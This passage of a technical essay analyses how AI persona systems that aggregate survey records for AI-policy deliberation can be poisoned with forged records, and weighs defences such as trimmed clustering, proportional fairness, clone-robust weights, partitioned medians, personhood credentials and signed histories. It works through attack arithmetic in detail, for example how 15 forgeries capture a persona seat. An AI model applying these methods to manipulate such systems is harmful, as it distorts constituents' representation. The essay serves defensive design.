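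Weighting each seat by the size of its cluster reduces the 15 records' direct weight to *m*/(*n* + *m*) again, or 4.8%. Their indirect effect can still be much larger. Suppose A supports a policy, B and C oppose it, and each group has 100 people. Without the attack, support is 33%. After the attack, A and B share a persona, which may answer either way. If it supports the policy, it casts 200 of the 315 votes, and support rises by 30 points to 63%, even though none of the poisoned records' own votes are in favour.

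A designer can restore the original bound by using personas only for discussion and counting each record's own answer, but this works only for questions the survey asked. For any other question, someone has to predict the answers, and the bound then depends on whether poisoned records can affect the predictions for honest ones.

### How much poisoning a clustering can take

The breakdown point of a statistic is the smallest poisoned share that can move it arbitrarily far. One record can move an average that far if answers have no upper limit, while moving a median that far takes half the pool. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues explain in *Robustness and Outliers* that one sufficiently remote record can take over a centre in k-medoids as well as in k-means, even though k-medoids adds up plain distances, as a median does. *Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means* (García-Escudero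 and Gordaliza, 1999) had already shown that making the penalty for distance grow more slowly does not solve the problem.

They found that trimming works better. Trimmed k-means sets aside a fixed number of records, those furthest from their nearest centre, and then recalculates the centres from the rest. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the records still set aside at the end belong to no cluster.

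In the example with groups A, B and C, the attacker needs this many records to capture a seat:

| Method | Clump 4 units from C | Clump as far away as the attacker likes |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 15 | 1 |
| k-medoids | 51 | 1 |
| Trimmed k-means, discarding 15 records | 28 | 16 |

Trimming nearly doubles the cost of the nearby attack. For the remote one, the attacker needs one record more than the method discards.

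Gallegos and Ritter (2009), in *Trimming algorithms for clustering contaminated grouped data and their robustness*, proved that this pattern also holds for a more general method, which lets clusters differ in size and shape up to a set limit. If the data have a clear cluster structure and the method discards a suitable number of records, replacing as many records as the method discards cannot move any centre arbitrarily far, but replacing one more can.

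Without that structure, the guarantee almost disappears. However many records the method discards, Gallegos and Ritter can construct a pool in which two forged records are enough to defeat it. The pool has one tight group and some scattered individuals who are far from the group and from each other. Two forged records that are close together but very far from everyone else form a tighter cluster than the scattered individuals do, so the method discards real people's records and keeps at least one forgery.

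Coretto and Hennig (2013), in *Consistency, breakdown robustness, and algorithms for robust improper maximum likelihood clustering*, point out that every result showing that it takes more than one bad record to break a clustering method depends on a condition on the data, usually that clusters are compact and far apart. *Robust Bregman Clustering* (2018) notes that with several clusters, the breakdown point can be much lower than the share of records the method discards. Political and moral opinions often vary gradually, so a persona builder can't assume that a pool of records forms such clusters.

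Survey scales limit the most extreme attacks. If each unit in the example is one point on a scale from 0 to 10, two records of 50 answers each can be at most about 71 units apart. To capture a seat, a single record needs to be about 14 units from C under k-means but more than 200 under k-medoids, which the scale makes impossible. Converting answers to standard deviations, as Flechtner did, weakens this protection.

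The breakdown point also understates the harm to A and B. The persona they share is only one unit away from each group, so by this measure almost nothing has changed, yet each group has lost its own persona. *Dissolution point and isolation robustness* (Hennig, 2008) proposes a measure for individual clusters that compares each original cluster with the most similar one after someone has added points. Here the closest match to A is a cluster in which only half the members come from A.

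Letting the number of clusters vary can prevent such mergers. Hennig (2023) writes in *Some issues in robust clustering* that reasonably well-separated clusters can survive even a large percentage of outliers if a standard statistical criterion chooses the number of clusters. In the example, a fourth seat would let A, B and C keep their personas and give the clump its own. With equal votes, A and B would then tie with C and the clump on a policy that A and B support. With votes weighted by size, A and B would win with 63%. Combining a variable number of clusters with weighted votes therefore protects both the groups' representation and the result, but an attacker who scatters forged records widely could make the discussion very long.

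### What proportional fairness promises

Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, begin with what groups of constituents deserve. If there are *n* records and *k* centres, any group of at least *n*/*k* records has a claim to a centre. The group *S* has a justified complaint if there is a possible centre *y* such that

*d*(*i*, *y*) < *D*ᵢ for every member *i* of *S*

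where *d* is distance and *D*ᵢ is the distance from *i* to the nearest existing centre. In other words, *y* would represent every member better than any current persona does. A clustering is proportional if no group of the required size has such a complaint.

An attacker who adds *m* records to *n* honest ones earns a claim when *m* is at least a *k*th of the new total, which means

*m* ≥ *n* / (*k* − 1)

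With 300 honest records and three centres, that takes 150 poisoned records, ten times as many as the attacker needed to capture a seat under k-means.

But proportional fairness guarantees seats to large groups without preventing small ones from getting them. The captured arrangement, in which the clump has a seat and A and B share one, is proportional. The pool now has 315 records, so a group needs 105 to claim a seat, and A and B have 100 each. Together they have enough, but no single new centre would be closer to 105 of them than the one they share. Chen and colleagues describe proportionality as robust to outliers because only sufficiently large groups can claim a seat. The outliers are too few to claim one, but their presence raises the size that other groups need.

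In this example, one added record would be enough to do that. With 301 records, a group needs 101 to have a claim, so all three groups lose theirs. Chen and colleagues' proposed algorithm, Greedy Capture, which works much like the selection step in SAGE, would then put one centre in A and B combined.

A spare seat makes a large difference. With four seats, each group of 100 keeps its claim until the attacker has added more than 100 records. In general, a group of *s* records keeps its claim as long as *m* is no more than *ks* − *n*. But more seats also make it easier for the attacker to gain a claim, which would take 100 records with four seats and 75 with five.

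Some pools have no exactly proportional clustering. Chen and colleagues show that in the worst case, every clustering leaves a group of the required size whose members would all be at least twice as close to a different centre. They also prove that Greedy Capture never does much worse, because in any group of that size or larger, at least one member would be at most 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times closer to the group's preferred centre.

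*Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (2026) also examines a weaker guarantee, FJR. Under FJR, a group's complaint counts only if the new centre would be closer to every member than the best-served member's centre is now. A group of exactly *n*/*k* members can therefore lose its protection if one of them already has a good representative.

Proportional fairness also doesn't ensure that a group gets the right number of seats. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) describes two groups of identical records, a large one that deserves ten centres and a small one that deserves one. Giving one centre to the large group and ten to the small one still counts as proportional, because everybody has a centre at distance zero and nobody can get closer. That may be harmless if the centres are parks or warehouses, but if they are personas with equal votes,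 the small group gets ten of the 11 votes. The paper proposes a stronger requirement that gives groups of identical records seats in proportion to their size and also applies when no two records are alike. Weighting votes by cluster size would also correct the count.

### Weights that ignore extra copies

Another approach lets an attacker add copies but gives them almost no extra influence. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) develops weights that do this for social media feeds, where one campaign may post many versions of the same message. An earlier paper by Berriaud and Wattenhofer, *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), covered only ordinary geometric space. The 2026 method works with any measure of distance that is the same in both directions and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route.

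Their simplest version calculates the weights as follows:

1. Choose a radius *r* and link all records that are no more than *r* apart.
2. Put linked records in the same class if they have exactly the same neighbours.
3. Give every class an equal share of the total weight, and divide it equally among the members.
4. Repeat this for every radius from 0 to a maximum, α, and average the results.

Averaging over many radii avoids a sharp cut-off between copies and different records. Two nearly identical records have the same neighbours at most radii, so they share their weight at those radii. Every record keeps some weight, and adding copies of one record barely changes the weights of distant records.

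Berriaud and colleagues tested this on a made-up feed of 26 posts, to which they added a campaign of 20 close variants of one post. With equal weights, the campaign took up almost half of the feed. With the new weights, it got about the same share as a few independent posts. In other simulations, as the number of copies grew, the campaign's share levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the copies' spread divided by α.

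The proved limit is much weaker than these results. If all the copies are within a distance ρ of the original and all radii count equally, the campaign's share is at most the earlier weight of the original and its neighbourhood, plus

2*n*²ρ / α

where *n* is the number of posts before the attack. The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula, so a million copies have the same limit as 20. But in the test feed, ρ was 5% of α, which makes the second term about 68, or 6,800%. Since no share can exceed 100%, the bound is no help there. For a pool of 300 records, keeping that term below 10% would require the copies to be within about half a millionth of α of the original, even before allowing for rounding in the survey answers. In practice, the proof covers only exact or almost exact copies.

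These weights also remove most of the information about how many people hold a view. If α is less than 2 in the example with A, B and C, each of the three real groups and the clump gets 25%, and the clump would get the same share with a single record. In the test feed, six similar posts from independent users also lost weight. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that any defence based on similarity will reduce the weight of genuine agreement when it looks like coordination. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves a related result about evidence, that a system with access only to reports cannot in general tell copies from independent agreement.

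An attacker can respond to clone-robust weights by spreading forged records more than α apart, so that each counts as a separate view. The weights would then give more influence to a varied set of forgeries than to a real community whose members agree. Clone-robust weights seem better suited to limiting repeated arguments in a discussion than to counting constituents.

### Splitting the pool and taking a median

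If one bad record can disrupt a clustering or a language model's summary, a system can run that step several times on separate parts of the pool. Suppose it splits the records into 21 groups, calculates a result for each, and takes the median. Each record belongs to one group, so ten poisoned records can corrupt at most ten groups, and the attacker cannot push the median outside the range of the clean groups' results. Even if all ten corrupted results are higher than the rest, the median is the 11th from the bottom, which is the highest of the 11 clean results.

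The idea comes from image classification. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) trained separate classifiers on separate parts of a dataset and combined their outputs by vote. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they could guarantee that the classifications of at least half the test images would withstand more than 500 images inserted into the training data. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, the same guarantee held for only nine inserted images.

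Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, extended this to numerical predictions by using the median. If *T* is an odd number of groups and *V* of them give results no higher than some limit, the median stays within that limit after any

*V* − (*T* + 1)/2

insertions or deletions. Suppose a policy passes if estimated support exceeds 50%, and 18 of the 21 groups put support at 50% or less. The policy then fails whatever an attacker does by inserting or deleting seven records, because at least 11 groups still reject it. Replacing a record counts as two changes unless the new version stays in the same group.

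That calculation assumes that one record can change a group's result completely. If all 21 groups currently reject the policy and changing each one takes at least three records, the attacker needs at least 33 records to change 11 of them, so the guarantee covers up to 32. In their experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee the accuracy of up to half of the test predictions when an attacker corrupted 1% of the training data, and up to 30% of the predictions when the attacker corrupted 4%.

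The guarantee has three requirements that a persona system could easily break:

- A fixed rule must assign each record to a group without looking at the other records. If the system sorts the pool and deals it out in order, one added record can move many others to different groups.
- Each group's calculation must give the same result whenever its records are the same, so the language model can't answer at random.
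- The groups must not share anything that the attacker can alter. If one set of instructions writes all the personas, changing it corrupts all 21 groups at once.

The guarantee is useful only if the clean groups also agree reasonably well. Suppose a pool of 315 people is split into 21 groups of 15. If 60% of the pool supports a policy, the highest result among 11 clean groups will typically be about 80% by chance, so ten well-placed poisoned records could raise the median by about 20 points. Replacing ten records would move a plain average of yes-or-no answers by at most 3.2 points. Splitting the pool therefore makes a simple count less robust, and is worthwhile only when a later step is much more fragile than counting.

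*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that it is hard to do much better for fragile steps. It conjectures, roughly, that if a task needs at least *q* clean records, the number of poisoned records any defence can withstand is at most proportional to *n*/*q*, where *n* is the total number of records. If the conjecture is true, splitting the data comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that each part uses the method that needs the least data.

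*K-bMOM* (2020) applies a related idea to clustering itself. It draws blocks of records and uses the median of their results, and finds that drawing blocks with replacement can improve on using separate blocks if there are enough of them. For an ordinary median of 21 separate block averages, the breakdown point is 10/*n* in a pool of *n* records, or 3.2% in a pool of 315. A persona system also needs to produce results that have a median, such as estimates of support for a policy, rather than written replies.

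### Small forged groups and small sincere ones

A defence that reads only the records and denies a persona to 15 forgeries can also deny one to 15 sincere people. Suppose two pools contain the same 315 records, but 15 of them are forged in one pool and come from members of a small religious community in the other. The defence must produce the same personas for both pools, so if it guarantees that the forgeries never get a persona, the community never gets one either.

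Hennig knows of no formal definition that separates a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster, and thinks even a single record may be a valid cluster. A high breakdown point, meaning that a method tolerates a large share of outliers, can therefore be undesirable, because the method achieves it by ignoring groups that may be real. García-Escudero and colleagues also point out that when attackers add records, no clustering method can be expected to withstand a share of forged records larger than the smallest real cluster's share. A compact forged group of that size will attract a centre more strongly than the real cluster does. They advise against trimming more records than the smallest group of interest contains.

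Following that advice requires knowing in advance which small groups matter. In Flechtner's energy assembly, three of the five clusters had only one or two members. A minimum cluster size of three would have removed those clusters and the five participants in them, out of 29. In a pool meant to represent 8 billion people, a 5% minimum would exclude groups of fewer than 400 million.

Even when there is no attack, trimming that always discards 15 of 300 records will remove the 15 honest people who fit the clusters worst. Proportional fairness has a similar effect on people with unusual views. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two of six people hold one view, two hold a slightly different one, and the last two are each far from everybody else. With three centres, each pair is entitled to one, so one of the isolated people has no centre nearby. K-means instead gives each isolated person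 a centre and makes the two pairs share the third, which is fairer to people with unusual views but easier for a forger to exploit.

An attacker can even use a minimum group size to silence a real group. If a group needs 5% of the pool to get a persona, a community with 15 of 300 records just qualifies. If the attacker adds one record with ordinary opinions, the community's share falls to 4.98% and it loses its persona. A fixed minimum of 15 records prevents this, but an attacker could meet that minimum with 15 forged records, however large the pool gets.

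The best compromise is probably to separate discussion from voting. A small cluster could keep its persona in the discussion, while the final count would use each record's own answer where one exists. Fifteen forged records would then have 4.8% of the votes, as would 15 sincere people. The agent for a forged persona could still persuade others, so the number and length of its messages would need limits, which would also apply to the sincere minority.

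Hennig argues that the data alone can't determine the minimum size of a cluster, and that choosing it takes judgement about the subject matter. For a system that sets AI policy, this is partly a political judgement about which minorities to hear. Designers should at least choose the minimum before they see the clusters, so that they can't set it to remove a group they dislike. They could also set small clusters aside instead of deleting them, and check whether real people supplied the records.

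## Checking where personas come from

The contents of 15 survey records don't show whether one forger wrote them or 15 members of a small community did. Telling the two apart requires a provenance check, which tests where a record came from, who supplied it and whether anyone changed it afterwards. Checking a persona's provenance involves four questions, each with its own check.

| Question | Check | How it can still fail |
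|---|---|---|
| Is there a real, eligible person? | Personhood credential or verified panel | The person lets software answer |
| Does the system count that person only once? | One token per person | The person sells or rents the token |
| Is the record unaltered? | Signature and edit history | The original answers were false |
| Does the persona still say what the person meant? | Review by that person | The person never looks |

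### One credential per person

A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a person without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements: an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder appears under a different pseudonym on each website. Nobody can link these pseudonyms, even if the websites and the issuer cooperate. A survey's operator would recognise the pseudonym of someone who tried to answer twice, and could refuse the second response without learning the person's name.

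A credential that proves only that its holder is a real person can't show that they live in the country whose policy is at stake. The issuer can address this by limiting eligibility. For example, Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could offer a credential to everyone with one of its tax numbers. The holder's ethnicity, education and party would still be self-reported, so five verified people could falsely claim to belong to a scarce group and take a share of its weight. Panels with persistent identities offer a weaker check of the same kind, though researchers dispute how well they keep out automated respondents.

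Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, describes a method that needs no documents at all, the pseudonym party:

1. People gather in a closed-off area, and at a fixed time the organisers shut the entrances.
2. The attendees leave one by one. Each shows a code, which an organiser scans once and which becomes that person's anonymous token.
3. The organisers publish the list of tokens.
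4. Anyone who was there, or who has seen the videos, can compare the length of the list with the size of the crowd.

The tokens expire at the next event. Events in several cities must happen at the same time so that nobody can attend two. Buying more computers doesn't help an attacker, as with a citizens' assembly that meets in one room. The public count also limits what corrupt organisers can do, although it works better for small crowds. Fifteen fake attendees would stand out among 300 real ones, but probably not among 30,000.

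### What is available in December 2026

European Union law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds official identification data, with one unique set per person. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using it to issue anonymous tokens. A person shows the wallet to an issuer once per period, and the issuer signs *k* tokens without seeing them. The person uses one token for each website visit. The token reveals only that a trusted issuer signed it, and the issuer can't recognise it later.

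Porcelli expects issuers to set *k* well above what ordinary reading requires. If *k* were 50, one person could answer a survey 50 times, so a value survey would need an issuer that sets *k* at 1. Even then, the current wallet design lets users hold several pseudonyms at one issuer and delete them, so someone who had used up their tokens could get more under a new pseudonym. The wallet's official framework includes a pseudonym that prevents this as a long-term requirement, but no wallet release has one yet. For now, a wallet can help show that a respondent exists, but not that a survey has counted them only once.

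The best-known private scheme is World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which identifies people by scanning their irises. It gives each person a separate code for each context, so a survey could use the codes to catch repeat answers. The World Foundation raised $52 million to expand the scheme (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). Zoom and several financial firms adopted it in October (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). By World's count, it has verified about 18 million people. They make up roughly 0.2% of the world's population and chose to take part, so they would be a poor sample of it.

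*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to AI agents, because agents are so easy to copy. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how one agent could inflate a vote by running hundreds of instances that all present the same valid credential. A persona system therefore has to count credentials rather than personas. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying each agent to a person who holds at most one root credential, but adds that no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials exists.

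Someone also has to verify the evidence. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined feedback about AI agents registered on public blockchains. On Base, one of these blockchains, some feedback included a self-declared proof that the reviewer had paid for the agent's work. The study flagged 92.6% of this feedback as coming from Sybil identities, the same rate as for feedback with no evidence of any interaction.

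### Signed records and edit histories

A digital signature lets people detect later changes to a record. When a constituent finishes a survey, their device calculates a short fingerprint of the answers and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one answer would produce a different fingerprint, so anyone with the matching public key can check whether the answers have changed since signing.

An edit history extends this to records that change legitimately. Each entry contains the new version, the signature of whoever made the change and the fingerprint of the previous entry. Rewriting an old entry breaks the link to the next one. If someone edits 46 of 640 personas, an auditor can identify which ones changed and whose key signed the edits, even when the model's random variation hides the effect on its answers.

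The protection depends on who holds the signing keys. If only the survey company signs the records, a user can detect a dataset that someone altered and uploaded again, but the company can still forge records. If constituents sign their own answers, the company can't change them undetected, but it could still invent constituents with new keys unless each key is tied to a personhood credential.

Signatures also don't reveal missing records. In the Remesh example, 31 like-minded participants together guarantee a place. If someone deleted one of their records, the other 30 signatures would still be valid. Publishing a list of all the fingerprints, much as Ford's organisers publish their tokens, would let the missing participant notice the deletion.

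A signed survey record doesn't protect the narrative that a language model later writes from it. The system also has to log and sign the model version, the instructions and the resulting text. Otherwise, someone could change the instructions that produce every persona without invalidating any constituent's signature.

### Why comparing records is not enough

Without such a history, a designer might look for copies by comparing the records themselves. Bara proves that this can't work in general. The proof concerns reports about an unknown fact, Θ. If *R* stands for the reports a system already has, a further report *Z* is an "epistemic Sybil extension" when

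*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

The left side measures how much information *Z* adds about Θ for someone who already knows *R*. A report that adds nothing is an epistemic Sybil even if it has a different author, wording and argument.

Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and two reports, each correct with probability *p* = 0.7, both say that it is true. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the statement is true is 0.7. If the two are independent, it is

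*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

The reports look the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports has to give the same answer in both. That answer will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them, even if we know exactly how reliable the reports are.

Bara then tested the consequences with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue by combining three figures. Each memo was slightly inaccurate, so rereading it could not reveal the exact revenue. Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94.0% of the time with one estimate, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, because the range had become far too narrow.

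A method that allowed for the shared memo kept coverage between 85% and 94%. In a second test, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 but varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, coverage was 40.0% for the method that assumed the reports were independent and 86.0% for the one that allowed for shared sources. With 16 memos, coverage was 92.7% for both.

The remaining error came largely from the model, which tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo. The correlation between these mistakes was about 0.72, and a later version of the method that allowed for it brought coverage back to about 95%. In Bara's model, *m* reports from one source are worth

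*m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

independent reports, where ρ is the overall correlation between the reports' errors. Bara's estimates imply a ρ of about 0.81, so 32 reports on one memo are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. Asking many personas a factual question may add similarly little if they all run on one model.

Another experiment tested a filter that removes duplicates by grouping reports with similar explanations. Bara took four reports, based either on one memo or on four, and replaced their explanations with stock text that was worded either similarly or differently, leaving the revenue estimates unchanged. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while changing the number of memos changed it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At a threshold tuned on separate data, the filter wrongly merged 62% of similarly worded pairs from different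 memos and wrongly separated 85% of differently worded pairs from the same memo. No other threshold reduced the larger of the two error rates below 85%. Bara designed the wording to mislead the filter and used one model and one task, so errors could be much less frequent in ordinary use.

### When to remove a duplicate persona

Such filters are hard to apply to persona pools, because language models can disguise copies of a profile and can also make different people sound alike. On the Habermolt platform, where AI agents take part in discussions for their users, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted in one discussion began with the same phrase. A strict filter might have merged dozens of real people. A forger could also have a model rewrite one profile 20 times in different styles.

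Bara's theorem is about evidence for facts, so it doesn't apply to votes on values. Suppose 1,000 people read the same article and decide they want stricter rules for AI companies. Their agreement adds hardly any evidence beyond the article itself that stricter rules would prevent harm. But each of them is still a constituent entitled to a vote, and a system that discounted their votes because they share a source would deny them their full say.

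An argument similar to Bara's does apply to the count itself. Two identical records should count as two if they come from different people and as one if the same person answered twice, but nobody can tell which happened from the records alone. Clone-robust weights have the same problem. The system should therefore remove a duplicate when both records trace back to the same person, and keep it when they come from different people, however similar their answers.

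Many policy questions involve both facts and values. For example, whether AI companies should need a licence depends partly on whether licensing works. If agents debate before they vote, the system should count constituents when it adds up the votes. But when an agent argues that "everyone agrees" licensing works, the system should count the independent sources behind that claim. Bara notes two limits to tracing sources: people can lie about where they got their information, and records with different stated sources may still share an unrecorded one.

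### Review by the person represented

Even a genuine, unaltered record can produce a persona that misrepresents the constituent. *Habermolt* shows how a system might let people correct this. Each user's agent conducts interviews and stores what it learns in a free-text memory, which it uses in every discussion. For each topic, the agent writes a short opinion from this memory and ranks the statements agents have proposed. It can join discussions without asking, on a schedule the user sets.

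Users can edit or withdraw anything the agent has written for them, or tell it to try again. A weekly email highlights the contribution that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform's own system revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the researchers mainly worry that people don't use the feature.

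Users who did ask for rewrites mostly wanted to tone down a claim, add a missing consideration or simplify the language. In nine of 12 such exchanges the user saved a revision, and in the other three the user gave up. In one of those three, the agent accepted the user's point about the failure of Soviet central planning but kept its conclusion in favour of world government. About half the requests followed an email that pointed users to risky contributions, so these cases aren't typical.

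Corrections usually updated the agent's memory but didn't change opinions it had already submitted in other discussions. Because the memory is one block of text, users can't trace which part led to a given opinion. The platform also doesn't record whether a user is correcting a mistake or has changed their mind. That distinction matters for detecting attacks, because only a mistake could be a sign of tampering.

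The weekly email has another weakness as a defence. The model that chooses the contribution compares it with the stored memory, so if an attacker changed that memory, a false opinion based on it would appear accurate.

Asking a random sample of people to check their personas would be more reliable than waiting for volunteers. If an attacker has altered 46 of 640 personas, a random sample of 60 has about a 99% chance of including at least one altered persona. The person it represents would still have to notice the change, and the edit history could then show who made it. Review doesn't help against fabricated respondents, because the forger will approve the persona.

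### Tracing a statement back to its sources

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes also checking the combined result. The system would split a group statement into clauses and score how closely each one resembles each participant's contribution. It would then regenerate the clause without a given contribution and measure how much the clause changed. Participants could look up what their contribution influenced, or which contributions led to a clause, and challenge a clause that misrepresented them.

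To test this tracing, Zaghouani would add paraphrased and near-duplicate contributions. The system would pass if less than 10% of the top three sources it lists change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The system would also keep every version of the links between clauses and contributions. The proposal is detailed but has no experimental results, so nobody knows how well any of this would work.

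Removing one contribution at a time could miss a coordinated attack. If 20 forged personas make the same argument, removing any one leaves 19, and the clause probably stays the same. Each of the 20 would then appear to have no influence. A better test would remove all the records from one supplier or one recruitment day together, which a signed history would make possible.

### Rented credentials, excluded people and verified liars

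People can sell or lend their credentials. *SoK* (2023) says that nothing can stop someone from legitimately getting a personhood token and then selling it, and mentions reports of a black market where buyers could acquire World identities in bulk. Idena, a blockchain network, tried to limit each person to one account by having everyone solve puzzles at the same time. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) says that the puzzles were meant to be too hard for AI and that the network had validated 4,012 identities. According to Porcelli, people later rented out their Idena keys to others who controlled the accounts.

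Porcelli replies that one token per person at least limits the damage, because people who rent out their only token can't use it themselves. An attacker needs a willing seller for every vote, which is much harder than running another copy of a program. But each vote bought from the leading side also lowers that side's count, so reversing a lead of 510 to 490 takes 21 fake respondents but only 11 bought votes.

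Ford suggests giving people a moment of enforced privacy at each event to protect them from coercion and vote buying. Expiring tokens would also force a buyer to pay again for each period. In a persona system, this expiry only helps if the personas expire too. Otherwise, a persona built from one purchased survey response could be used to answer questions for years.

Identity checks also exclude people. Ford objects that official documents leave out stateless people and many refugees, and that biometric systems fail some users and put their privacy at risk. Pseudonym parties avoid these problems but require people to attend in person. If a check excludes most of a small group, the few members who pass get higher survey weights, so an attacker gains more influence from each persona falsely labeled as a member. Accepting several kinds of credential would include more people, but someone who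 qualifies for three could be counted three times unless the issuers can detect the overlap without identifying anyone.

Anonymous tokens solve only part of the privacy problem. In Porcelli's design, a state that runs the issuer can find out who obtained tokens, though not where they used them. The survey record may be more revealing, because a profile with someone's age, region, occupation and opinions can identify them without a name. Zaghouani warns that detailed tracing may discourage people from speaking openly, and recommends keeping as little data as possible after a discussion. That recommendation conflicts with keeping a complete edit history. One compromise would be to delete the answers and keep only their signed fingerprints, but auditors could no longer rebuild a persona from its record.

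A verified person can also lie, or let a chatbot answer. Porcelli's design deliberately allows people to use software within their own quota, and the website can't detect when they do. But issuing one credential per person can ensure that each person votes only once, which is necessary for a median to discourage exaggeration. For the median to work, the personas must also represent people's views accurately, and that still depends on the language model.
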